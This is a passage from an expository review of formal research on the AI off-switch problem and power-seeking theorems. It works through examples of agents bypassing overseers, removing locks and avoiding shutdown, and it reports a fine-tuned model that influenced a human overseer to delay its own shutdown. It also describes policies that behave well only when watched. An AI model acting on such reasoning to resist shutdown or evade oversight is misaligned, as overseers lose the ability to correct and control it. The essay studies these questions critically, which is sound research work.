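The first term is larger when the robot is less certain of U and the overseer pays more attention to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the interruptions were random. A robot that is certain of U should defer only to someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain.

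Deferring to a person is sometimes a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### Neth's criticism

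In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that AI agents are not guaranteed to defer to humans, because the assumptions behind the off-switch game are too strong. In the main example, an AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice's answers are misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. An answer might be misleading because of a bad connection, because Alice is lying, or because she doesn't know what she wants.

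In this example, hearing Alice's answer never makes Rob expect to do worse, but being bound by it does. Suppose that Alice's error rate is 2 percent and Rob hears her say no. Rob should then be about 84 percent sure that she doesn't want the hotel. But booking it leaves her only 5 worse off on average if she doesn't want it, and 45 better off if she does, so Rob books anyway.

Neth also questions whether agents will always want to learn. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected result of a decision, but the proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them, and agents that don't assign exact probabilities can also avoid it. Exact updating is computationally intractable,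 so a real system will at best approximate it. If an agent thinks there is any chance that it will update wrongly, it should refuse free information in some situations. This result doesn't show how often an agent would face such situations.

Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably refuse to defer if Alice is unreliable and Rob has sensible beliefs. But part of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, because the robot would defer to people whenever it might be wrong. If deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. In Neth's example, a robot confident in a plan to stop climate change carries it out without asking, permanently turning the sky orange.

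Neth responds to the objection that failures to defer might be very rare by arguing that a single failure could be catastrophic and that people often send misleading signals about what they want.

The threshold is only 1.2 percent because Rob has little to learn. Even when Alice errs 2 percent of the time, Rob loses only about 0.3 out of 40 by deferring. The off-switch game includes no penalty for disabling the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave for future work. If Rob lost 5 by bypassing Alice, Rob would defer until her error rate reached about 13 percent.

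Higher stakes can also raise the threshold. If Rob gives a 1 percent chance to a disaster worth −1,000 and otherwise has the same beliefs as before, deferring is the better choice until Alice's error rate reaches about 21 percent. Thorstad relies on this kind of case in the argument about shutdown requests, and cites Neth's paper as "pushback" without answering it in detail. The argument works for a robot that already takes the disaster seriously, but Neth's concern about initial beliefs remains. A robot that gives the disaster no chance will act without deferring when Alice's error rate is above 1.2 percent, however bad the disaster would be.

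### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side have private information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that a robot may then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who wants exactly the same outcome.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The AI doesn't know this, but it knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

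| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. They do best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. The person answers as before but no longer blocks old code on version 1.0, where it would have worked. In this example, bypassing the off switch benefits the person too.

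An AI loses nothing by deferring to a person who knows everything it knows. If the AI instead knows everything the person knows, there is no benefit in letting the person decide. Garber and colleagues show that between these two cases, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often in the best joint plan.

An overseer's answer can be useful and still not be worth asking for. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) applies one penalty for asking and another for the person's effort in checking. If the person simply trusts the AI, asking only adds the first penalty. If they step in, asking is worthwhile only when the correction gains more than the two penalties combined.

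Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot might disable its switch, learn what people want from another source, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage for agents with a wide range of goals. It accepts the off-switch result and limits its argument to agents that treat their goals as settled and see intervention as mere interference.

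Another approach is to reward deference directly. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, an AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. It learns to ask because of the rewards it receives, and it need not be uncertain about what people want. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact separate parts of the agent's utility, all ranked above its task. Success at the task can then never make up for a failure to defer, and Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game. In the file-deletion example, however, an agent that always asked would give up 3/4 on average compared with the best joint plan.

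## What "most reward functions" says about an agent's goals

The power-seeking theorems concern the share of reward functions in an orbit for which removing a restriction is best, such as the 5/7 for a very patient robot that makes one final choice about the lock. That share is a probability only if every member of the orbit is equally likely to be the robot's reward function, which the theorems don't imply.

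Turner and colleagues point out that their results hold even when we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimise. Suppose we know that the robot's favourite state is room A with the lock on. It will keep the lock, yet 5/7 of the ways of reshuffling its rewards still favour removing it. We would get the same count for a robot that is certain to remove the lock, so we can't use the count to tell the two robots apart.

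Turner and colleagues argue that the results matter because we often don't know an agent's reward function. A developer may know the environment but not the extra rewards that engineers will add to speed up learning or encourage exploration. People who reason about future systems know even less. The share of the orbit is a reasonable probability if our uncertainty treats all states alike, but our uncertainty usually doesn't, because designers try to specify good reward functions, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

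Suppose designers succeed 95 percent of the time in giving the robot a reward function that makes it keep the lock, and otherwise it gets a random member of the orbit. Removing the lock is then best with probability 0.05 × 5/7, or about 3.6 percent. That probability would be 0 if the designers' mistakes only swapped the rewards of A and B with the lock on, and 5 percent if the mistakes always made C too attractive. The orbit count therefore affects the probability only when designers make mistakes, and only if those mistakes are spread evenly over the orbit.

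*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) calls this problem designer neutrality. The theorems make almost no assumptions about the people who build an agent, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgment. Choosing the right reward function may be hard, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Reshuffled values

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that the reshuffling is "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, and the fact that other arrangements of those values would lead to different behaviour gives it no reason to do anything.

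Thorstad's example uses the same environment that Turner and colleagues use to illustrate their theorems. From the start state, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has an entrance and two other states. The agent values the start state and both entrances at 0. The first row of the table gives its values for the other five states. Each of the other rows swaps the value of shutdown with that of one state in a room.

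| Shutdown | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | shut down |
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | go right |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | go left |

These eight values can be arranged in 1,680 ways. A perfectly patient agent strictly prefers one of the rooms in 1,210 of them, or 72 percent. Shutdown is the single best choice in 321 and ties for best in the other 149. Although most arrangements favor a room, the agent in the first row will shut down.

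Turner and colleagues might mean that this agent is lucky to have such values, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. Thorstad replies that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A different upbringing might have given him different values, but it could not easily have reversed these two. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to arrange the four values, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. With 99 crimes, the share would be 99 percent, but adding crimes to the list does not make him any more likely to commit one.

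Thorstad concludes that a superintelligent agent with a good, if imperfect, ability to learn values would not need luck to prefer shutting down over disempowering humanity. This conclusion depends on an assumption about training as much as the opposite one does. Turner and colleagues' model includes no training, so it can't settle which reshuffled values an agent might easily have had. Thorstad's objection still shows that counting those values isn't enough.

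### Dividing one state into ten

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose a perfectly patient robot can shut down or settle in one of five rooms, and that these six end states all have different rewards. Shutdown is best for 1/6 of the orbit. Now suppose the robot can leave one of ten messages on a small screen as it shuts down. If we treat each message as a separate end state, ten of the fifteen end states are shutdown, so shutting down is best for 2/3 of the orbit.

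Thorstad makes the same point with an environment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. Every state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so the theorems imply that entering the network is at least as good as entering a room under most reward functions.

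According to Thorstad, this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then we can easily make agents safe by teaching them about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then they can no longer count each state separately. But their argument that agents avoid shutdown relies on counting states separately.

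The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. An agent in Dreamland is still running and can choose where to go, so its options there are real choices under the theorems. The ten messages count as ten options only because the robot chooses which one to leave. If the screen shows a message at random, shutdown is a single gamble over ten outcomes, and with uniform rewards it beats all five rooms only about 4 percent of the time. An agent whose goals concern the outside world also would not be tempted by Dreamland, however many options it contains.

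The second half is harder to answer, and it applies directly to restrictions. In the on/off model, the robot can end up in A or B with the lock on, or in any of the five rooms with the lock off. Suppose there is also a lamp that works only while the lock is on, and the robot can set it to any of ten colours. There are then twenty possible end states with the lock on and five with it off, so removing the lock is best for 1/5 of the orbit instead of 5/7. If the lamp instead works only while the lock is off, there are two end states with the lock on and fifty with it off, so removing the lock is best for 96 percent of the orbit.

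A modeller could leave the lamp out, but it is hard to say in general which details belong in a model. How the modeller divides the world into states affects the majority claim. But if a robot cares only about which room it is in, removing the lock never makes it worse off, whether or not the model includes the lamp.

### Goals defined over features

One response is to count only goals that depend on features of a state that people might care about. In Pac-Man, for example, players get points for eating dots rather than for reaching an arbitrary list of positions in the maze. Nobody could specify a separate reward for each state in an environment with a trillion states, and most ways of reshuffling a sensible goal's rewards among the states produce a list that follows no simple rule.

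Turner later extended the theorems to goals of this kind. In one of his examples, an agent can go left, where it can reach two end states, or right, where it can reach three. If every state has its own reward, going right is best for three-fifths of each orbit of distinct rewards. If the reward instead depends only on the shape drawn on each end state, we reshuffle the rewards for the shapes. The left path leads only to triangles, while the right path leads to circles and stars. Going right is then best in two-thirds of cases, because it leads to two of the three shapes.

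The majority remains after the change to features if swapping states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping them. A copy of one set of states inside another then gives a copy of one set of features inside another, and the matching argument works as before.

Reshuffling the weights in a reward function can't always turn an agent that prefers one option into an agent that prefers the other. Suppose the left path ends at the position (−1, −1), the right path ends at (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. If both weights are negative, the agent should go left. Swapping the weights leaves both of them negative, so the agent should still go left.

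The same thing can happen with resources. Turner imagines training an agent to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with a reward that adds up the resources it has left at the end, each multiplied by a weight. If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource, and it has to survive to do so. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and is then indifferent to losing. Reshuffling negative weights never makes any of them positive. Agents that seek resources are therefore the majority only if people rarely specify goals with no positive weights. That seems likely, but it isn't part of the theorem.

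The general condition requires that if people might plausibly specify a goal that favours the smaller set of options, they might also plausibly specify the reshuffled goals that favour the larger set. Turner expects this to usually hold in the situations that matter, because people have very flexible ways of specifying objectives. The mathematics provides no evidence for or against that judgment.

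Features can also change how much a restriction blocks. Suppose the robot cares only about what kind of room it ends up in. Rooms A and D are offices, B and C are storerooms, and E is a laboratory. With the lock in place, the robot can reach an office or a storeroom. If each kind of room is equally likely to be its favourite, it gains from removing the lock with probability 1/3, compared with 3/5 when each room had its own reward. If E were another office, the lock would still block three rooms, but removing it would never help because the robot could already reach both kinds of room.

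The choice of features can produce almost any majority. Suppose a robot first decides whether to shut down, then presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps. While the robot is running, each button lights a different lamp. After shutdown it sees only darkness, although in the standard model it still formally chooses a button at every step.

| What the goal depends on | Possible outcomes if the robot keeps running | Possible outcomes if it shuts down | Share of goals for which running is best |
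|---|---|---|---|
| Every button press and observation | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |
| Every observation | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The last observation | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Whether the robot is running | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Most people would probably choose one of the middle rows, since few goals concern which dead buttons a robot presses. Defining goals over features solves the problem of the ten messages, because we can decide that the messages don't matter. But the result then depends heavily on that decision, as it previously did on the count of states.

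### Gallow's random desires

Gallow takes a different approach in *Instrumental Divergence* and starts with probabilities. He grants, for the sake of argument, that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Each way the world might turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies the agent. Gallow makes three assumptions about these numbers:

- we expect the same number for every outcome;
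- a number is as likely to fall a given distance above this average as below it;
- learning how much the agent likes some outcomes tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Outcomes include which action the agent took, so the agent can care about its actions too. A robot might want to leave the lock alone as an end in itself.

Gallow proves that under these assumptions, the agent is as likely to prefer any one plan to another as the reverse, where a plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face. The agent can still be more likely to remove a restriction than to keep it. Readers of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft that he posted online for comments, pointed out that it compares single plans and not first steps. In the on/off model with a final choice, five of the robot's seven plans begin by removing the lock. If the robot's liking for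 each outcome follows the same distribution, each plan has a 1/7 chance of being best. The robot is then as likely to prefer "remove the lock and enter C" to "keep the lock and enter A" as the reverse, but it removes the lock with probability 5/7.

Gallow reaches a similar conclusion. He finds that random desires produce biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more options later. He does not find a general bias towards survival, resources, better thinking or better technology.

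Gallow illustrates the bias towards later choices with a game in which an agent is offered one prize a day and can take it or leave it. Taking a prize ends the game. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent will wait on the first day nine times out of ten. The bias exists whether the agent commits to a whole plan at the start or decides again at each step.

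This bias favors removing the lock if the robot must make a single, final decision. But if it can keep the lock for now and remove it later, seven of the twelve plans begin by keeping the lock and five begin by removing it. Early and late removal count as different outcomes here, so if each plan is equally likely to be best, the robot keeps the lock at first with probability 7/12.

A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk being shut down. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same decision again. Most plans begin by playing, because playing leads to further choices, so an agent with random desires will usually risk its life. Similarly, an agent might leave its off switch working, or even make shutdown more likely, if doing so could lead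 to a longer series of decisions.

The bias against chance can work against removal. If an action leads to outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Gallow measures how little it leaves to chance by

√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

This number is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for an even gamble between two outcomes, and about 0.32 for an even gamble among ten. If the agent's liking for each outcome follows the same normal distribution, our uncertainty about how much it will like an action is proportional to this number. An agent rarely loves an even gamble among ten outcomes, because it is unlikely to love all ten. It is also unlikely to hate the gamble, but that doesn't make it more likely to choose it, because an agent chooses the action it likes best. In Gallow's example, three actions have 38, 33 and 29 percent chances of being best, so the bias can be small.

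The effect can be larger when an agent has several plans. Suppose that keeping the lock still lets the robot enter A or B with certainty, but removing it provokes an unpredictable response. Each of the robot's five plans after removal is then an even gamble between two outcomes, and no two plans share an outcome. With normally distributed desires, the chance that removal is best falls from 71 to about 61 percent. If each plan is a gamble among ten outcomes, the chance falls to about 42 percent, so keeping the lock is more likely to be best. In reply to a reader, Gallow said he had no idea which of these two biases would be stronger in a complicated decision.

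The bias towards keeping present desires matters for restrictions that let people change an agent's goals. In Gallow's example, an agent will later choose between a and b. It will certainly choose a if it lets its desires change now, but it can choose whichever it prefers if it keeps them. Two of the three possible outcomes therefore involve keeping its desires, so if the agent is equally likely to like any of the three best, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow thinks such an agent may resist being shut down to have its desires changed.

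Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that an action is more likely than it would be if all the available actions were equally likely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. He also proves that if an agent makes a single choice among n actions, each action has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best. With four actions, that probability is at least 12.5 percent for each, however much the action leaves to chance.

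### Similar outcomes

Several readers of the draft objected to the assumption that how much an agent values one outcome is no evidence of how much it values another. We should expect an agent to value similar outcomes about equally. For example, a robot that highly values being in room A with the lamp set to red probably also highly values being there with the lamp set to blue.

This objection doesn't always weaken the case that agents will remove restrictions. Suppose the robot cares almost only about which room it is in, so the lock and the lamp serve only as random tie-breakers. The table compares this case with independent desires, for a perfectly patient robot that is equally likely to like any room best.

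| Choice | Independent desires | Similar outcomes valued almost equally |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the lock | 5/7 (71%) | 4/5 (80%) |
| Remove the lock, with ten lamp colours available only while it is on | 1/5 (20%) | 7/11 (64%) |
| Shut down, with ten messages to choose from | 2/3 (67%) | 1/6 (17%) |

In the first row, the robot removes the lock in the three-fifths of cases where it likes C, D or E best. It also removes the lock in half of the cases where it likes A or B best, because its choice there depends on a tiny preference about the lock. Removal is therefore more common than under independent desires, although, as before, almost any drawback to removing the lock would deter a robot that likes A or B best.

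In the other two rows, dividing a state into many versions changes the count less drastically because we value similar outcomes similarly. This supports the second half of Thorstad's dilemma, because the count becomes more reasonable only when we add information about the goals. Gallow answered his critics by asking which distribution they would use instead. He had chosen the one that seemed most natural, and thought it a charitable way to interpret the claim that an agent with unknown goals will probably seek power.

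### When different goals need different kinds of power

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow does. He allows an agent's utilities for different outcomes to depend on one another, as long as every reshuffling of those utilities among the outcomes is equally likely. But this means the utilities of every pair of outcomes must be related in the same way, which excludes a robot known to value two versions of room A more similarly than it values room A and room C.

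Tarsney considers an agent more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of gambles over outcomes. If removing a restriction adds options without taking any away, a random agent is more likely to remove it than to keep it, but not certain to. Tarsney also identifies a stronger case, in which the agent's set of gambles grows in every direction, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes gains.

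Unlocking room C gains nothing for a robot that likes A best, but removing a limit on a general-purpose resource can help a robot whichever room it prefers. Suppose a limit on computing power makes the robot clumsy, so that it reaches the room it wants 80 percent of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the five at random. Without the limit, it would reach the room it wants 90 percent of the time. With room rewards of 6, 2, 10, 0 and 4, removing the limit raises its average reward from 8.88 to 9.44. It would also gain with any other rewards, unless all five were equal. Tarsney cautions that it takes a good deal of idealisation to assume that money, energy or computing power helps with every possible goal.

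The conclusions are weaker when we have to relabel outcomes to compare two sets of gambles. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can take one of two actions. The first gives it a gamble over outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets it choose between two gambles over the same outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second action offers more options, a copy of the first action's gamble with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped and an extra gamble. But only agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 would pick the extra gamble, and they would choose the second action anyway. An agent with random goals is therefore equally likely to take either action. Removing a restriction can similarly add an option without adding any goals for which removal is best.

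In many cases, neither set of options contains a copy of the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of option sets by overall power predicts what random agents will choose. His proof compares two kinds of power, and we can adapt it to a restriction that protects the robot from bad outcomes. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. If the robot keeps the restriction, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other four equally likely. If it removes the restriction, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/7, leaving the other four at 1/7 each.

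| The robot's goal | Value of keeping the restriction | Value of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 6/7 |
| One outcome worth 1, four worth 0 | 1/4 | 3/7 |

A robot that is easy to please keeps the restriction because it cares most about avoiding the one bad outcome, while a robot that is hard to please removes it to improve its chance of the one good outcome. Reshuffling which outcome is good or bad changes neither decision, so keeping the restriction is best for every goal in the first orbit and removing it is best for every goal in the second. Neither action is therefore best for most goals in the theorems' sense. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know whether it is easy or hard to please, and reshuffling its goal never changes that.

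Tarsney thinks that this matters less for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome they choose. Such power would help with almost any goal, unless the agent expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. If future agents instead live in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is risky, the tendency may be of little use in predicting what they will do. Presumably the same is true of restrictions. An agent that could control almost everything after removing a restriction has a reason to remove it whether the agent is easy or hard to please, but few restrictions are the only thing preventing an agent from gaining that much control.

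An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney grants that a strong enough aversion could outweigh any benefit of power, so we could never be certain what such agents would do. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion to it, and agents may still seek power more often than not. We may know more than that, particularly about an agent's attitude to restrictions, because developers can train agents to respect them.

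Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to it. He notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about, but his theorems don't establish that probability for any real system. One reader of Gallow's draft went further and called the idea of "most goals" arbitrary at best. This reader thought the only non-arbitrary way to weigh goals is by how likely they are to result from the training procedures people actually use.

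## Whether trained goals fit the assumptions

Training makes a system much more likely to end up with some goals than others, if it has any goals at all. Turner and Tadepalli ask how the trained system would change if developers reshuffled the reward. Krakovna and Kramar keep the reward fixed and ask which goals a system could have learned from it.

### Retargeting the training process

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the decision procedure can be an entire training process that takes a reward function as input and produces a policy. The policy makes some outcomes more likely than others, and the process is retargetable if reshuffling the reward function changes which outcomes those are.

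Turner and Tadepalli work through this for *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose that developers reward the player at the end of an episode for the items it is carrying, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. The reward function then consists of four weights, for keys, swords, torches and amulets, and reshuffling it means exchanging those weights. Whether this can get the trained player to leave the first room depends on how well the training algorithm explores:

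- DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, whatever the weights, so it isn't retargetable.
- Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If the weights are all positive and different, and the trained player still stays in the first room with its key, then the key must be worth more than the sword. Exchanging those two weights makes the player leave.
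- Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has found, can probably explore much more of the level and is more retargetable still.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be generally more retargetable, because a useful training method can teach an agent many different tasks. They suggest that once reinforcement learning is good enough, "trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world". In 2022 they thought training was not yet dangerous in this way, because agents couldn't learn the complex behaviour needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

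The argument applies to the delivery robot only if the robot sometimes opens the lock during training. If it never does, the rewards in C, D and E can't affect what it learns, just as rewards outside the first room can't affect DQN.

The argument also requires that the reshuffled rewards are ones a developer might use. In the on/off model with a final choice, there are 5,040 ways to assign seven different rewards to the robot's seven possible end states, and removing the lock is best in 5/7 of them. But suppose developers only use assignments in which both states with the lock on have higher rewards than any state with it off. Keeping the lock is best in all 240 of these. Any swap that would make removal best produces a reward function the developers would not use, so the theorem no longer shows that removal is best for most of the reward functions they might use.

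A small penalty for removal will not have this effect, because a sufficiently patient robot will accept a one-off loss to reach C. The condition is certain to fail only if every reward function that developers might use penalises removal by more than the robot could gain from it.

Even then, we can't conclude that the trained robot will leave locks alone. That depends on what it learns from the penalties.

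### Reward and goals

Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's argument, also from 2022, that capable training methods don't necessarily produce a policy that tries to maximise reward. In many of these methods, the reward determines how each training step changes the network, making some actions more likely and others less. The network doesn't have to represent the reward or aim at it afterwards. A robot rewarded for reaching room A might learn to go to A, to take the corridor that led there in training, or to go wherever it sees parcels. In a 2023 note on his corrigibility results, Turner doubted their practical relevance for the same reason, that reward functions are not goals.

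*The Veto Variable*, which itself relies on the power-seeking theorems, treats this as a general caution against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones. The caution applies less to Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument, which only requires the trained system's behaviour to change when the reward does. But that argument counts the reward functions developers could have chosen, so we still need to know what the system learned from the one they chose.

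### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in the states it visited during training.

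One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's behaviour. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where one action certainly leads to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the unvisited states didn't affect what was optimal in training, so swapping them gives another training-compatible goal.

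The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state, one the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, room A is worth 2 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Staying in A brings 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4 in total, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown is worth 2 and A is worth 10 per step, or 20 in total, so the agent goes to A.

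More generally, let V be the discounted number of times the agent visits the recurrent state. If γ is high enough, V is greater than 1. For shutdown to be best, its reward must be at least V times that of the recurrent state. After the swap, the agent can get V times the old shutdown reward by returning to the recurrent state, which is more than it would get by shutting down.

If there are n such recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals in each orbit, ignoring ties. With five rooms, this share is at least five-sixths. Krakovna and Kramar turn the share into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the training-compatible set.

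The result depends on the assumption that rewards aren't negative. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot can either shut down, receiving that reward once, or go directly to one of five rooms and stay there. If the six rewards are 1 to 6, the robot avoids shutdown in all 720 arrangements, because the best room brings a total of at least 50 and shutting down brings at most 6. Subtracting 7 from every reward preserves their order, but the robot now shuts down in all 720 arrangements, because the best room brings a total of at most −10 and shutting down brings at least −6.

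Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax several assumptions: that rewards are non-negative, that the discount rate is high, that the environment is finite, that the goal is chosen at random, and that the agent learns a goal at all. *The Veto Variable* describes the result as analytic, not experimental, and says that it replaces one idealisation, that the agent behaves optimally, with another, that the agent's goal fits its training.

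### A familiar lock and a new one

Suppose developers penalised the robot each time it removed a certain lock in training, and it learned to leave that lock in place. By definition, keeping the lock is then optimal for every training-compatible goal, so Krakovna and Kramar's argument gives no reason to expect the robot to remove it.

Now suppose the robot arrives in a new building where the lock and every state it can reach are new to it. Any swap of the rewards in those states still fits the training. For a perfectly patient robot with a single, final choice, removing the lock is therefore still best for 5/7 of each orbit. If all these goals are equally likely, the robot has a 71 percent chance of removing the lock, regardless of the penalties in the first building.

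The probability changes if training has already fixed some of the rewards. Suppose that, with the lock on, training has fixed the reward for room A at a value a and the reward for room B at a lower value. The rewards of the five states with the lock off are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Removing the lock is then best with probability 1 − a⁵, which is 92 percent if a is 0.6 and 41 percent if a is 0.9. A robot that already has a very good option is therefore less likely to remove the lock, even if the rewards with the lock off are random.

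Penalties can also leave it unclear what the robot has learned. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that policies with misaligned goals would follow human preferences only as long as they expected supervisors to penalise them for doing otherwise. If developers penalised every removal in training, "leave locks alone" and "leave locks alone when someone will notice" would both fit the robot's behaviour. The two goals lead to different actions only when the robot thinks nobody will notice. Krakovna and Kramar's set includes both goals, and we can't tell from the penalties alone which training is likelier to produce.

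### Do learned concepts carry over?

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with an agent's training are equally likely. In his example, you come across someone's unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it, or use it to scare children. You have never been in this situation, but you know enough about theft and cruelty to walk away. If you were equally likely to have any goal that fitted your past behaviour, your chance of walking away would be at most one-half, and it would fall as the number of other options grew.

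Thorstad argues that today's leading AI systems also learn concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases very reliably, though not perfectly. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either, and a robot that has learned to respect one lock may well respect another.

Suppose the reward in the robot's learned goal is the value of the room minus a fixed loss for having removed a lock, and the loss is the same in every building. Swapping the rewards of individual states in the new building would usually produce a goal that doesn't have this form, and so one the robot couldn't have. Like the earlier bonus for leaving the lock on, a loss of 0.5 per step reduces the share of very patient robots that remove the lock from 60 to about 10 percent.

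In an online exchange about the theorems, one participant expected the argument to fail if a neural network of fixed size represents the reward function, since such a network can't store a separate reward for each state. Another replied that the argument only requires some inputs the network hasn't seen, which nearly always exist when the inputs are images. But it also requires that the network's responses to those inputs can change without changing its responses to the inputs it has seen, and that training is about as likely to produce either version of the network.

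Even if Thorstad is right, we might still expect trained systems to cross limits, because what they learn about doing their tasks may also carry over. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 short problems about collecting coins. In each problem, pressing a button delayed shutdown and put a more valuable coin within reach. The model's reward was the value of the coin, and it learned to press the button every time.

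They then gave the model 100 new problems in which it could influence when a human overseer would shut it down. It chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time, although this reduced human oversight. In their example problem, the model would collect 21 coins if the overseer shut it down early and 46 if late, with a 90 percent chance of an early shutdown. Influencing the overseer would reduce that chance to 25 percent, but would also reduce the coins to 8 if the shutdown was early and 30 if late. The expected number of coins would rise only from 23.5 to 24.5.

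The training problem that Cullen and colleagues print does not mention an overseer, so the model seems to have carried over a general habit of choosing whatever brings more coins on average. This supports Thorstad's claim that learning generalises, but here the learning generalised towards less oversight. Even if a robot's goals aren't random, we might expect it to remove a new lock when it has learned much about completing deliveries and little about respecting locks.

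The evidence for this is limited, though, because the training had already rewarded the model for delaying shutdown, and the problem text included the statement that influencing the overseer would maximise expected value. Cullen and colleagues also compare two fine-tuned versions of the model only with each other, so we can't tell how often the original model would have made this choice.

Thorstad grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make systems safer, but points out that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't show this. Thorstad also expects a system to comply more often with an urgent, well-explained shutdown request than with the unexplained shutdown announcements used in some tests of language models.

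### Training an agent not to prefer a longer run

Thorstad argues that feasible technical solutions could overcome the challenge that Turner and colleagues raise. One proposed solution would give agents a kind of preference that the theorems don't cover.

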